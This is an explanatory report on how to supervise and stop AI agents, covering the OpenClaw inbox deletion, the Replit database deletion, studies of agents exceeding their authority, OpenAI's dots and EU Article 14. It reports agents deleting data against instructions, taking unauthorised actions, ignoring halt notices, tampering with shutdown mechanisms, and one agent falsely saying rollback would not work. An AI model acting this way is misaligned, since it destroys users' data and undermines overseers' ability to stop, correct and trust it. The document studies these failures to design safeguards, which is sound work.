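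Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Fortune says it deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says it deleted hundreds of emails. The agent seems to have moved them to the bin, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days, so the loss may not have been permanent.

The cause isn't certain either. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had already removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and that she wondered whether she had missed one. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, and it said that it did and that it had violated the rule. The agent's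 answer is poor evidence that the instruction survived compaction, because Yue's question repeated the rule.

### Where the design failed

The agent could delete email the whole time, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the conversation. Software could have enforced the limit by giving the agent read-only access to the inbox, or by refusing every delete command until Yue pressed a button. If the agent had then forgotten the instruction and tried to delete email, it would have received an error message.

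A permanent ban on deleting would also block deletions the user needs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise a scripted day of 18 agent actions. Some of the deletions, purchases and messages were necessary for the day's goals, and some went beyond them. The software therefore needs a way to lift the ban for particular items the user has approved.

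Making the agent's memory more reliable would help less, partly because an agent can break a rule it still remembers. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends that after every summary the software reload standing rules from their original files and keep the user's typed messages word for word, up to a size limit. Even then, some instructions can get lost. If a user restricts the agent by clicking an option, the software may not store the click as a typed message, and the summary can drop it. One huge pasted document can also use up all the space for messages.

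OpenClaw also treated Yue's attempts to stop it as ordinary conversation. It recognised some phrases as commands to abort, but hers don't seem to have been among them. Release notes published just after the incident (OpenClaw, 2026) describe adding "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to an existing list, so a plain "stop" might well have worked.

According to OpenClaw's current help page, all three of Yue's messages would now stop the agent, but a stop phrase works only if it is the whole message. If a user writes "Stop, those are the wrong emails", OpenClaw by default passes the message to the agent as guidance at the next model call. A looser rule might abort a job when someone writes "stop sending me the weather". A stop button avoids this problem because it has only one meaning.

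The only stop that worked was on the Mac mini. A dependable remote stop has to reach the software that runs the agent without passing through the model. Even then, it won't arrive if the phone has no signal, so it makes sense to cap how many emails the agent can delete without further input from the user.

Finally, the agent could delete emails in bulk without first showing Yue a list, so she found out from the commands appearing in her chat. An enforced limit or a preview would have prevented the deletion. A better stop control would only have reduced the damage, because Yue had to notice that something was wrong before she could use it.

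### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a milder version of Yue's story. Emily asks an agent only to suggest emails to archive or delete, but it deletes a few promotional emails itself. She loses nothing important.

The researchers, mostly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 44 real cases of agents going beyond their instructions. They expanded these into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and office work. For each task they specified the request, what counted as finishing it, and which actions the user had not authorised. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but not post there from the user's account.

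An agent could always finish the task within its limits, but the simulated software did nothing to stop it from exceeding them. The agent could also ask a simulated user questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took at least one of the unauthorised actions in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6% for the worst, which used GLM 5.3.

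Overall, agents overstepped almost as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). They also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so finishing the task did not show that an agent had stayed within its limits. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%). One ordinary pressure is having so much material that the agent loses track of a limit set early on, which Yue thinks happened with her agent.

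Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may have prevented some violations, but agents may also have asked in runs where they were already more cautious and would have stayed within their limits anyway. The simulated user refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a person with approval fatigue would approve some.

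According to the paper, a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. The researchers built the tasks around situations known to lead agents astray, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower. However, the graders looked only for actions listed in advance and would have missed other violations. Each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so the results provide little evidence about jobs that last for hours. An AI model did the grading, but it agreed with a human on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

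Because nothing in the test enforced the limits, the 19.2% is best read as a measure of how effective written instructions are on their own. Products that block unauthorised actions should do better.

Newer models can still act before they know whether they are allowed to. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents doing company work, agents looked something up before acting in more than 99% of runs. But in 32.8% of the runs where the action was unauthorised, they did harm before they had enough evidence to decide. The rate was lower for OpenAI's Astra (7.2%) and Sol (9.7%), largely because these models usually read the policy first. Some other models looked up the policy and opened protected records at the same time. Software could hold back the action until the policy check is complete.

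Users complain about missing confirmations more than unnecessary ones. Of the reports of failed delegation collected for *Babysitting AI Agents*, 4.2% involved an agent taking a consequential action without the confirmation it needed, and 1.2% involved a needless request for permission or input. People are presumably more likely to report a lost file than an annoying question, so this doesn't show that agents should ask more often.

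### What a stop control has to settle

The EU's AI Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure in high-risk systems. Adding the button is easier than deciding what the software should do with an action already in progress when someone presses it.

Suppose an agent is deleting 2,000 emails at ten a second, the user presses stop after five seconds, and the software lets the current command finish. If one command covers all 2,000 emails, the user loses them all. If each command covers 20, the user loses at most 20 more after pressing stop. Letting a command finish is therefore reasonable only when commands are small. Killing a long command immediately limits the damage but may leave a file half written, so the user needs to know that the command was interrupted.

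The interface may also report that a command has stopped when it is still running. Joshi tested this in Crewroom, Joshi's own agent program, by pressing the interrupt key during a 30-second command. In one mode, the program immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end in all three attempts. Someone who believed the message might start repairing files while the command was still changing them.

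Queued actions can also continue after the user stops the agent. Joshi recommends checking for a stop before every action and every request to the model, because checking only once per step can let an extra action through. The software should also withdraw any open permission prompt. Otherwise, a late tap on "Allow" could run the step after the user has stopped the agent.

Messages can wait in a queue too. Claude Code holds most commands users type while it is working and runs them when the current turn ends. After a stop, an interface should show any waiting messages and let the user delete them, so an old instruction doesn't restart the work.

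*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when an agent has delegated work to helpers, they can keep running after the agent has ended. If an agent had assigned one helper to each mail folder, several could continue deleting email after the user stopped it. The stop command has to reach every helper, and the interface should say "stopped" only when all of them have confirmed it. OpenClaw's help page tells users to ask the agent to kill background processes, which is little use when the agent itself is malfunctioning.

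The user then needs to know what the agent finished, what it was doing and what it never started. Sometimes this can't be determined from the software's records. If the software sends a payment and the connection fails before the bank replies, the payment may or may not have gone through. Joshi recommends recording each such action before it runs, labelling the result "outcome unknown", and checking before trying again. The check avoids paying for the same hotel twice, though some actions, such as deleting an email, are safe to repeat.

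An agent should resume work only when the user says so, and it should receive an accurate account of why it stopped. Joshi describes programs that reported to the model that the user had refused an action when the user had only stopped the run. The agent might then avoid a step that the user still wants. Software that restarts automatically after a crash can also restart a job that the user stopped on purpose.

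Joshi's list comes mainly from building one program, which its builder also tested. It is a useful checklist, but it can't show how common these faults are.

### Whether agents stop when told to

Several experiments show why a stop control shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), agents ran a harmless server check. After their first or second command, they received a written notice to halt, either in a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

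GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of 40 trials. When the notice to stop appeared in the command output, their replies never mentioned it. When it came as a message, they still ran about 2.5 more commands on average. Their replies always acknowledged the message, but typically only after they had finished the job.

Ignoring instructions in command output is partly a good habit, because attackers hide instructions there, but that doesn't excuse ignoring the message. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials even when the message was in the output, so the failure isn't universal.

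In another test, with six models, the written notice alone stopped 28 of 120 runs, 20 of them with Gemini. When the software running the agent checked for the notice and ended the run itself, it stopped all 120 and none of the 60 runs that had no notice. As Munirathinam says, the perfect score follows from the design, since the model's output doesn't affect whether the run continues.

Most of the models are old, and the check they finished was harmless. Newer models may well obey more often, particularly if they can detect that they are causing harm. But Munirathinam also cites an earlier experiment in which several models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. The stop control should therefore be somewhere the agent can't alter it, for the same reason that Magentic-UI's approval button had to be out of its agent's reach.

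Users often want to correct an agent without abandoning the job. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models handled such changes on 165 web tasks by adding, correcting or withdrawing part of the request 60% of the way through. After an added requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks and the weakest about 23%.

Opus had reached about 50% within ten actions of the new message, and the other models levelled off at around the same point. If an agent hasn't acted on a correction after about ten actions, stopping it is probably better than waiting longer.

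The comparison runs in this experiment never received the new information, so they can't show how many tasks the agents would have failed even with the full request from the start. The corrections also never invalidated earlier work. An agent that has deleted the wrong emails has to restore them as well as change what it does next, which is presumably harder.

Late corrections can also make a model's answers less accurate if they arrive while it is reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, changed maths and programming problems while models were working on them, and accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late. Most errors came from models failing to accept and use the new information. Adding a short instruction to the change fixed this on the easier maths problems. The experiment covered single answers from downloadable models,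 so it is only indirect evidence about agents. Still, after a major change of plan, it may be safer to stop the agent and give it a complete new request than to send a correction while it works.

### Previews, staged changes, checkpoints and rollback

A stop leaves the user with whatever the agent has already done. Four methods can prevent or repair unwanted changes:

| | How it works | In the inbox | What it can't do |
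|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Shows the proposed changes before any of them happen | A list of emails to delete, grouped by sender | Make the user notice a mistake |
| Staged change | Keeps the change in a separate copy or holding area until the user accepts it | Emails go to a "To delete" folder | Contain effects that reach other people |
| Checkpoint | Saves the state at one moment | A record of every email's folder and labels | Protect anything it didn't save |
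| Rollback | Returns things to the saved state | The emails go back to their folders | Take back an email the agent sent |

Previews take time to read, and users are likely to skim a long one, as they do repeated permission prompts. Showing a random sample doesn't help much. If 5% of the emails in a large group are worth keeping, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). If 1% are worth keeping, the chance is only 18%. A preview should therefore begin with the most likely mistakes, such as emails from people the user has written to.

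Staging takes almost none of the user's time, because the agent can do all its work and the user can check it later. It also gives the user a second chance to spot a problem that wasn't caught during the preview.

Rollback is simple if nothing else has changed since the checkpoint. But if Yue had filed 30 emails by hand in that time, restoring the whole inbox would undo her work too. Software can avoid this by logging each of the agent's changes and reversing only those. If the user has since changed the same email, the software should let the user choose which version to keep.

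The agent also mustn't be able to destroy the means of recovery. If it can empty the bin or delete backups, it might do so when told to clear out everything old.

If an agent emails the wrong people, the user can apologise, but none of these methods can make the recipients forget what they have read. Email services that offer to "undo" sending usually just delay it by a few seconds. An agent's messages could wait for several minutes, which would be a problem only if they were urgent. Refunds are limited too, because they are new transactions that the seller may refuse, and they don't bring back a hotel room that someone else has since booked.

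### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, an online coding service, deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building with it. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that rollback wouldn't work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. The interface should therefore include a restore button with its own list of available backups, so that users don't have to rely on the agent to tell them what they can recover.

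Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes within days. Replit began automatically separating the development database from the live one. Masad also pointed to a one-click restore for the whole project and said the company was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and chat but not change the code. Another update would make the agent search Replit's documentation.

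Separating the databases is the strongest of these changes, because an agent with no access to the live database can't delete it, whatever it forgets or misunderstands. The developer can still let it experiment freely on the other copy, so the protection slows the work very little. Applying the changes to the live database later still requires a preview and a backup.

The planning mode would enforce the kind of limit that Lemkin and Yue could only put in words. Searching the documentation may prevent some mistakes, but only if the agent acts on what it reads. Restoring the whole project is quick but can also remove good work done since the last checkpoint.

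### The inbox task, redesigned

The same ideas would change Yue's task as follows:

1. Yue asks for suggestions. The interface shows "Suggest only", and the software gives the agent read-only access to the inbox. This setting is stored outside the conversation, so compaction can't remove it.
2. The agent sorts the old emails into groups, such as newsletters and delivery notices, and lists separately any it is unsure about.
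3. Yue reviews the groups on her phone, with the likeliest mistakes at the top. She can keep a single email, a sender or a whole group.
4. She approves a fixed list of emails. Approval doesn't cover new mail or any other action.
5. The software saves each email's folder and labels, then moves the approved emails to a "To delete" folder in batches of 20. This step doesn't need a language model, so there is nothing to reinterpret her request.
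6. Her phone shows how many emails have moved, next to a stop button connected directly to the software. If she presses it, the current batch finishes, the rest stay where they are, and she sees both lists. If the software loses contact with her phone, it pauses after the current batch.
7. The emails stay in the folder for 30 days. Yue can restore one email, a group or everything, and the agent can't empty the folder.

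Suppose the inbox holds 3,000 old emails. At two seconds each, deciding on them by hand would take 100 minutes. With this design, Yue might spend one minute writing the request, five minutes reviewing 15 groups at 20 seconds each, and four minutes checking 48 doubtful emails at five seconds each. She would save 90 minutes, minus any time spent restoring emails she had mistakenly approved for deletion. Somebody who already deletes newsletters by searching for the sender would save much less.

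Nobody has tested this design, and the grouping could still mislead Yue. If the agent files a solicitor's letter under "Newsletters" and she approves the group, the letter will be gone after 30 days even though every control worked as intended. The software could reduce that risk by excluding emails with attachments, or from people she has replied to, from bulk deletion, but she would then have a longer list to check by hand.

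## OpenAI's dots: supervising agents that work while the user is away

OpenAI's dots, launched on 29 September 2026, are agents that run in the cloud and keep working after the user has closed the app. Their users can't run to the machine doing the work, as Summer Yue could run to the computer that was deleting her email. A dot does what its user asks, but it also looks for other ways to help, so it may start work the user doesn't know about. Users therefore depend on rules they set beforehand, approvals along the way, and an account of the work when they come back.

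### From Operator to dots

Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer with a browser, and that plugins can connect it to over 4,000 apps. Users can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. OpenAI says dots can do jobs such as scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and debugging computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that less than a day before the launch, OpenAI delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

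OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was designed for a user who was present. It worked in a browser that the user could watch and take over. That July, OpenAI built Operator's main functions into a successor, according to the release notes for *ChatGPT agent* (2025). It still started from a request, such as planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) says that the agent would prompt the user to log in to websites.

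*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can now sign in using a password manager. A dot no longer has to stop for the user to log in, which is almost essential when it works at night. But the login prompt also told users which account the dot was about to enter and let them refuse. An interface that drops the prompt should let users choose in advance which accounts a dot may open.

### An invoice nobody asked for

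Users set up a dot by giving it a goal, connecting the apps it needs and defining what it can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two more controls: Custom Rules, where users can record their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions.

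An invented example shows what these controls leave to the agent. Maya, a freelance illustrator, has connected her email, calendar and accounting software to a dot. A client writes that the final drawings look great. The dot finds no invoice for the job, drafts one for £1,800 and asks Maya whether to send it. She reads the invoice and taps "Approve".

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which apps the dot can use | Maya, during set-up |
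| Whether the client's email means the job is finished | The dot |
| Whether an invoice is worth preparing today | The dot |
| The amount, due date and wording | The dot, though Maya can change them |
| Whether to send the invoice | Maya |
| Which other jobs to leave for later | The dot |

Maya made the decision with the most serious consequences, and it took her a few seconds. This is a good use of a permission prompt because she can easily judge the client's name and the amount. But the prompt does little to help her check whether the dot understood the email. If the client had added "one small change to come", the invoice would be premature, and Maya couldn't tell that from the invoice, even if it were drafted perfectly. Quoting the client's sentence above the amount would let her check the reason for the invoice as well as its contents.

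Maya might also know something that isn't in any connected app. For example, she may have told the client on the phone that she would wait until their new budget year to invoice them. No check of the dot's action can catch this mistake, but Maya can if she asks herself whether she wants to send an invoice at all. A finished draft with an "Approve" button makes that question easy to skip.

Removing access is a blunter control, but it doesn't depend on the dot's judgement. If Maya disconnects the accounting software, the dot can still remind her about the invoice but can't create it there. Disconnecting an app doesn't reverse earlier actions, and the dot may already have copied information from the app into its own files. The interface should therefore show Maya what the dot has kept and let her delete it.

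### Rules set in advance

The most useful standing rules distinguish research from actions that commit the user. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, Amanda Caswell is happy for AI to find her a better deal on her internet bill, but considers signing her up with a new provider very different. A rule could let the dot compare prices freely but require it to ask before it starts, changes or cancels a contract.

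If a rule like this takes 60 seconds to write and replaces one 10-second question a day, the user recovers the time spent writing it in six days. The rule also works while the user is asleep, when a question would go unanswered until morning.

However, the user writes the rule before knowing what will come up. "Accept meetings my manager proposes" is a sensible rule, but it gives the wrong result if the manager proposes a meeting during the user's holiday. Rules can also conflict, as when a user tells a dot never to write to clients at weekends but also tells it to answer urgent client emails within an hour. A separate check also works much better when somebody has stated the relevant limit, as the tests with Claude Code showed.

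An interface could make up for some of this by testing each new rule on the past week. If Maya writes "send routine invoices without asking", the interface could list the four invoices the rule would have covered, so she can check whether she would have wanted to stop any. LookOut's manual mode did something similar by showing what the software would have done. The interface could also name the rule behind each action, so a user who disagrees with the action knows which rule to change.

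ChatGPT has a more limited form of standing instruction. With some connected apps, users can describe an event to follow and what ChatGPT should do when it happens. OpenAI's example is preparing a summary when new information arrives in a channel. The user chooses both the trigger and the response, so there should be fewer surprises. But the user also has to think of the task, whereas a dot can notice an unpaid invoice that Maya had forgotten.

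### The December expansion and an early user

At first, only subscribers to some of OpenAI's more expensive plans could use dots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use them. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan and to Plus and Pro users in Europe. The same day, the UK's data protection regulator said OpenAI had agreed to voluntary monitoring of dots in the UK, according to KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots*.

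The expansion gave users more to supervise. In the US, Plus users get Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT once the user approves them. A new activity view lets people monitor, stop or redirect background work. Because the dot's computer is in the cloud, users can't run to it as Yue ran to the Mac mini. The activity view is the closest substitute, so it needs to work even when the dot doesn't follow instructions.

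At launch, dots were off by default for organisations on OpenAI's Enterprise plan. Ortiz reports that enterprise teams can try them at no extra cost until 13 January, when they will be on by default. An employee could then have a dot available without anyone having decided that it suits their work, so a clear first screen about access and permissions will matter more.

Ortiz's own experience is the best argument for unrequested help. She had been sceptical and had rarely found a good use for an agent. Then she set up a dot on a whim and, without entering anything else, began getting notifications about things it had noticed, which she writes "honestly amazed me". People who can't think what to delegate get little from an agent that waits for instructions, however capable it is.

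But this is one enthusiastic reporter's account. Data on how many notifications people find useful, and how long they spend on the rest, would be more informative. If each takes 15 seconds to read and a useful one saves ten minutes, notifications save time overall as long as more than one in 40 is useful. That ratio is LookOut's threshold for asking (*d*/*B*, or 15/600). The calculation ignores broken concentration and the risk that users stop reading the messages.

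### What to send now and what to hold back

An agent that runs in the background can interrupt at any time of day. OpenAI began testing text messages from dots with Pro users in the US on 28 October, including updates a dot sends without being asked. A text reaches people in a shop or on a train, which is useful if a hotel is about to release a room but a nuisance if the text is about a cheaper phone contract that will still be available next week.

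Grouping the less urgent questions can save a lot of time. Suppose a dot has 12 questions in a day, each takes the user 20 seconds to answer, and the user needs 60 seconds to get back to other work after each interruption. Answering the questions in two batches takes six minutes in total, compared with 16 minutes if they arrive one at a time.

Batching delays questions, so the dot needs a rule for when to interrupt. In this example, asking immediately takes an extra 60 seconds of the user's time. If waiting for the next batch carries a 10% chance of losing a booking that would take 15 minutes to replace, the expected loss is 90 seconds and the dot should interrupt. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 45 seconds and the question can wait. Such chances are hard to estimate, but deadlines are definite, so the dot can use them to decide. Users could also set the batch times themselves.

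Earlier research reviewed by Chang and colleagues found that how disruptive an interruption is also depends on its timing and the complexity of the person's task. Some older systems estimated how busy people were and held notifications until a better moment. A dot with access to a calendar could avoid meetings, but it would have more trouble telling whether someone at their desk is concentrating on a difficult paragraph or reading the news.

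The interface also needs a rule for when nobody answers. CowPilot, the browser extension that ran its next action unless the user objected within five seconds, could treat silence as consent because the user was watching, but silence from someone who is asleep doesn't indicate consent. A dot should continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer, leave the rest, and show clearly what it is waiting for.

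### Sidekick: signals while away and a replay on return

*Sidekick*, the prototype with the coloured warning window, is one of the more careful attempts to help people work alongside an agent. Chang and colleagues first surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and interviewed three experts in computer-use agents. Twelve of the participants turned to other tasks while the AI worked, and some kept switching back to check on it. One checked constantly "because I don't want to lose my flow". With computer-use agents, people often didn't check until long after the agent had finished or got stuck.

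Sidekick behaves differently depending on where the user's attention is:

- While the user works on something else, a small window shows one sentence about the agent's progress, a thumbnail of its screen and a colour that changes as failed actions accumulate.
- When the user returns, Sidekick plays a narrated replay of the agent's actions over its screenshots. The agent stays paused until the replay ends. Coloured marks then show which changes are recent.
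- While the user watches, Sidekick speaks the agent's reasoning aloud, highlights what it refers to, and plays sounds for clicks and typing.

The researchers tested it with 30 people recruited at their institution, with an average age of 22.6. Participants imagined they were teaching assistants with an arithmetic assignment due and a spreadsheet of marks to fill in. They did two-digit sums while an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied marks into three columns of 16 cells. The researchers had told the agent to put two mistakes in each column.

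Each correct sum earned one point and each wrong sum lost one. A correct cell earned three points, a blank cell earned none, and a wrong cell lost 12. The researchers chose the 12-point penalty after pilot tests in which people ignored the agent's errors when the penalty was smaller and avoided using the agent when it was larger.

Each person did eight sessions of eight minutes. They worked by hand in the first and last. In the other six they used the agent, twice with each of three interfaces: an ordinary chat window, chat plus a small window of written updates, and Sidekick. The researchers varied the order.

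| | By hand | Chat | Chat and written updates | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Spreadsheet score | Not given | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Spreadsheet errors | Not given | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Switches between tasks | Not applicable | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds spent monitoring per switch | Not applicable | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Perceived workload | 64 | 53 | 56 | 54 |

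Both chat and Sidekick clearly beat working by hand. Sidekick also beat the written updates by a wide margin, but its lead over plain chat in the total score was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.079). Sidekick was clearly better than chat only on the spreadsheet.

Nearly all of that spreadsheet lead came from fixing mistakes. Correcting a wrong cell turns a loss of 12 points into a gain of three, so each correction is worth 15 points. Sidekick users had 1.2 fewer errors than chat users, which accounts for about 18 points of their lead of about 20.

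This may have slowed their arithmetic. Subtracting the spreadsheet scores from the totals suggests that they scored about five points less on the sums than chat users did. That difference was not significant either, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the feedback didn't interfere with the sums, but the data can't rule out a small loss. If wrong cells had earned nothing, 1.2 corrections would have been worth less than four points, which is less than they seem to have lost on the sums. This is only a rough guide, because people would have behaved differently under other rules, but it suggests that the extra signals are worth having mainly when an undetected mistake has serious consequences.

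The written updates did worst of the three, possibly because their window never changed colour. One participant said it "made it seem everything was fine". Others found they couldn't read and do sums at the same time. A status line that looks the same whether the agent is doing well or badly may be worse than none, because it gives people a reason not to check.

Because the experiment tested all of Sidekick's features together, it is harder to tell which ones helped. Twenty-one participants said the colours made the agent's state clear. But the colour changed only after several failed actions in a row, so two wrong marks scattered through a column might not have triggered a change. The replay, thumbnails and summaries probably did much to expose those mistakes. Not everyone liked having so many features. One participant preferred plain chat and asked for a simple colour cue on demand.

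People also watched Sidekick far more closely than they would watch a dot. They switched tasks about 12 times in eight minutes. If each switch included 8.6 seconds of monitoring, they spent more than a fifth of the session on it. One participant said that "monitoring becomes an extra task". For someone who leaves a dot alone all afternoon, the replay is more relevant than the coloured window.

After several hours of work, even a replay would be too long to watch. Chang and colleagues suggest layered summaries that start with the most consequential results and the most likely errors. For Maya, the first layer might read: "One invoice is waiting for your approval. Nothing has been sent. I assumed the Hartley job is finished." She could open the client's email from there and ignore the 40 steps that led to the summary.

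### Several agents at once

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT has been able since October to have several agents work on different parts of a task, while users follow their progress in the conversation and open each finished part to see what the agent did. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also describes specialist dots for organisations. Each additional agent gives the user another piece of work to remember.

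Suppose an agent works for 18 minutes before it needs its user, and each visit takes two minutes, mostly spent working out what the agent has been doing. Five such agents would take up half of the user's time. If a good summary cut each visit to one minute, they would take up about 16 minutes of every hour. Helping the user catch up faster can therefore save as much time as halving how often the agents need help.

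This calculation assumes that the agents take turns, but two may need the user at once, and one will then have to wait. A user who has just answered a question about a hotel may also carry a wrong assumption into a question about an invoice, so switching between agents could make mistakes more likely as well as take time.

One list of everything waiting for a decision would help more than five separate windows. Chang and colleagues propose combining progress into a single view and using colour to mark conflicts between agents, such as two that are changing the same document. They tested Sidekick with only one agent, so this idea is untested. Showing conflicts first seems useful, because a user who checks each agent separately could approve two reasonable actions that make no sense together. For example, one dot might book a train to Leeds for a meeting while another moves that meeting to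 a video call.

### Who chooses the work

Sidekick's participants knew what their agent was supposed to be doing. But when a dot looks for its own work, the user may approve every action and still lose some control over how the day goes.

There is a good case that proactive help increases user agency. People forget to send invoices, overpay for internet access and miss deadlines buried in long emails, and none of this reflects their priorities. A dot that finds these problems gives its user choices they wouldn't otherwise have. It also saves them the time it takes to describe a task, which is the first deduction in the net-time formula.

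But a dot can work only with what it can see. Email and calendars are full of other people's requests, while a half-formed idea for a book may exist only in Maya's head. If the dot raises ten small jobs every morning, all sensible and nearly finished, Maya could spend her most productive hour approving them. She could reject any of them, but she couldn't choose the order in which they arrived, and she would probably miss what the dot had left out, since the trace studies found that people are poor at spotting what is missing.

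A dot also doesn't save Maya time when it does jobs she would otherwise have skipped, as METR noted of coding agents. A comparison of internet providers may save her money, but checking it takes time she would have spent drawing.

An agent can also influence the instructions it receives. In October OpenAI released a test feature for Codex, its coding agent, that predicts the user's next message. Pressing Tab puts the prediction in the message box, where the user can edit it. Requiring the user to then send the message is a sensible precaution. But predictions are on by default, and a user who accepts most of them is letting software suggest what work to do and write the message requesting it.

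How serious this is depends on whether the dot's suggestions match what the user would choose if they had the same information and time to think. Approval rates can't measure that, because Maya might approve nine offers out of ten, each worth doing, and still reach the end of the month without having started her book.

Letting users state what matters before they see any offers would be an easy safeguard. Maya could type "finish the book proposal; hold anything that can wait until Friday", and the dot would then need a reason related to that aim to interrupt her. She could also limit it to three suggestions a day and review the rest when she has time. This would take her perhaps 20 seconds each morning, and she would occasionally miss a bargain.

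An experiment could show whether such a safeguard is needed. Researchers could ask people each morning what they most want to get done, randomly turn a dot's unrequested suggestions on or off for the day, and check in the evening what they had finished. If people finished more small jobs on days with suggestions but made less progress on their stated priorities, the dot would be saving them time on tasks but also shifting their time away from those priorities.

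## Proposals to regulate the interface and support the person overseeing

So far, developers have mostly decided which controls an agent's users get, and they can change their minds, as Anthropic did when it replaced most of Claude Code's prompts. Lawmakers could make some controls compulsory. The EU has passed a law that does this for a limited group of systems, and some researchers want to regulate agents' interfaces more widely. Others argue that compulsory controls will achieve little unless the people using them get more support.

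A useful test of all these ideas is a simple rule that an agent must get the user's confirmation before it makes a payment. Magentic-UI's testers widely supported asking for confirmation then, and several products already do. It is harder to write the rule so that it protects people without wasting their time.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to do this must be able to:

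- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure to bring the system to a halt in a safe state

The safeguards have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The system's developer (the "provider") can build them in or specify them for the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer").

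Article 14 doesn't specify how often a system must ask for approval. It requires a specific human check only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

Suppose a public authority uses a high-risk agent to pay welfare benefits. Article 14 wouldn't necessarily require a confirmation before each payment. The provider might instead hold payments for a few hours so that an official could cancel them. If it chose a confirmation prompt, an official with 300 payments to approve in a morning could refuse any of them but wouldn't have time to judge them.

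The law's mention of automation bias doesn't solve this, because it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias. Expertise isn't a reliable defence either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier also describe an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider can warn about automation bias in its manual, but the deployer decides how many payments each official has to check.

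### Which agents it covers, and when

A system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices, or because it helps keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because it is used in certain areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

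Booking a hotel, clearing an inbox, ordering a pizza and fixing a failing software test fall outside these categories. An agent also doesn't automatically become high-risk when it is built into a regulated product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, explains that software meant only for user assistance or convenience isn't a safety component. An agent that only reorders paper for a hospital scanner should therefore not be classed as high-risk just because the scanner is high-risk.

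General-purpose agents are harder to classify, since the same agent could book a hotel and rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if the company presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's marketing promotes them. An agent sold for "any office task" might therefore need to comply with the high-risk rules even if most customers use it for travel. The guidelines are a draft from May 2026, and even the final version won't be binding.

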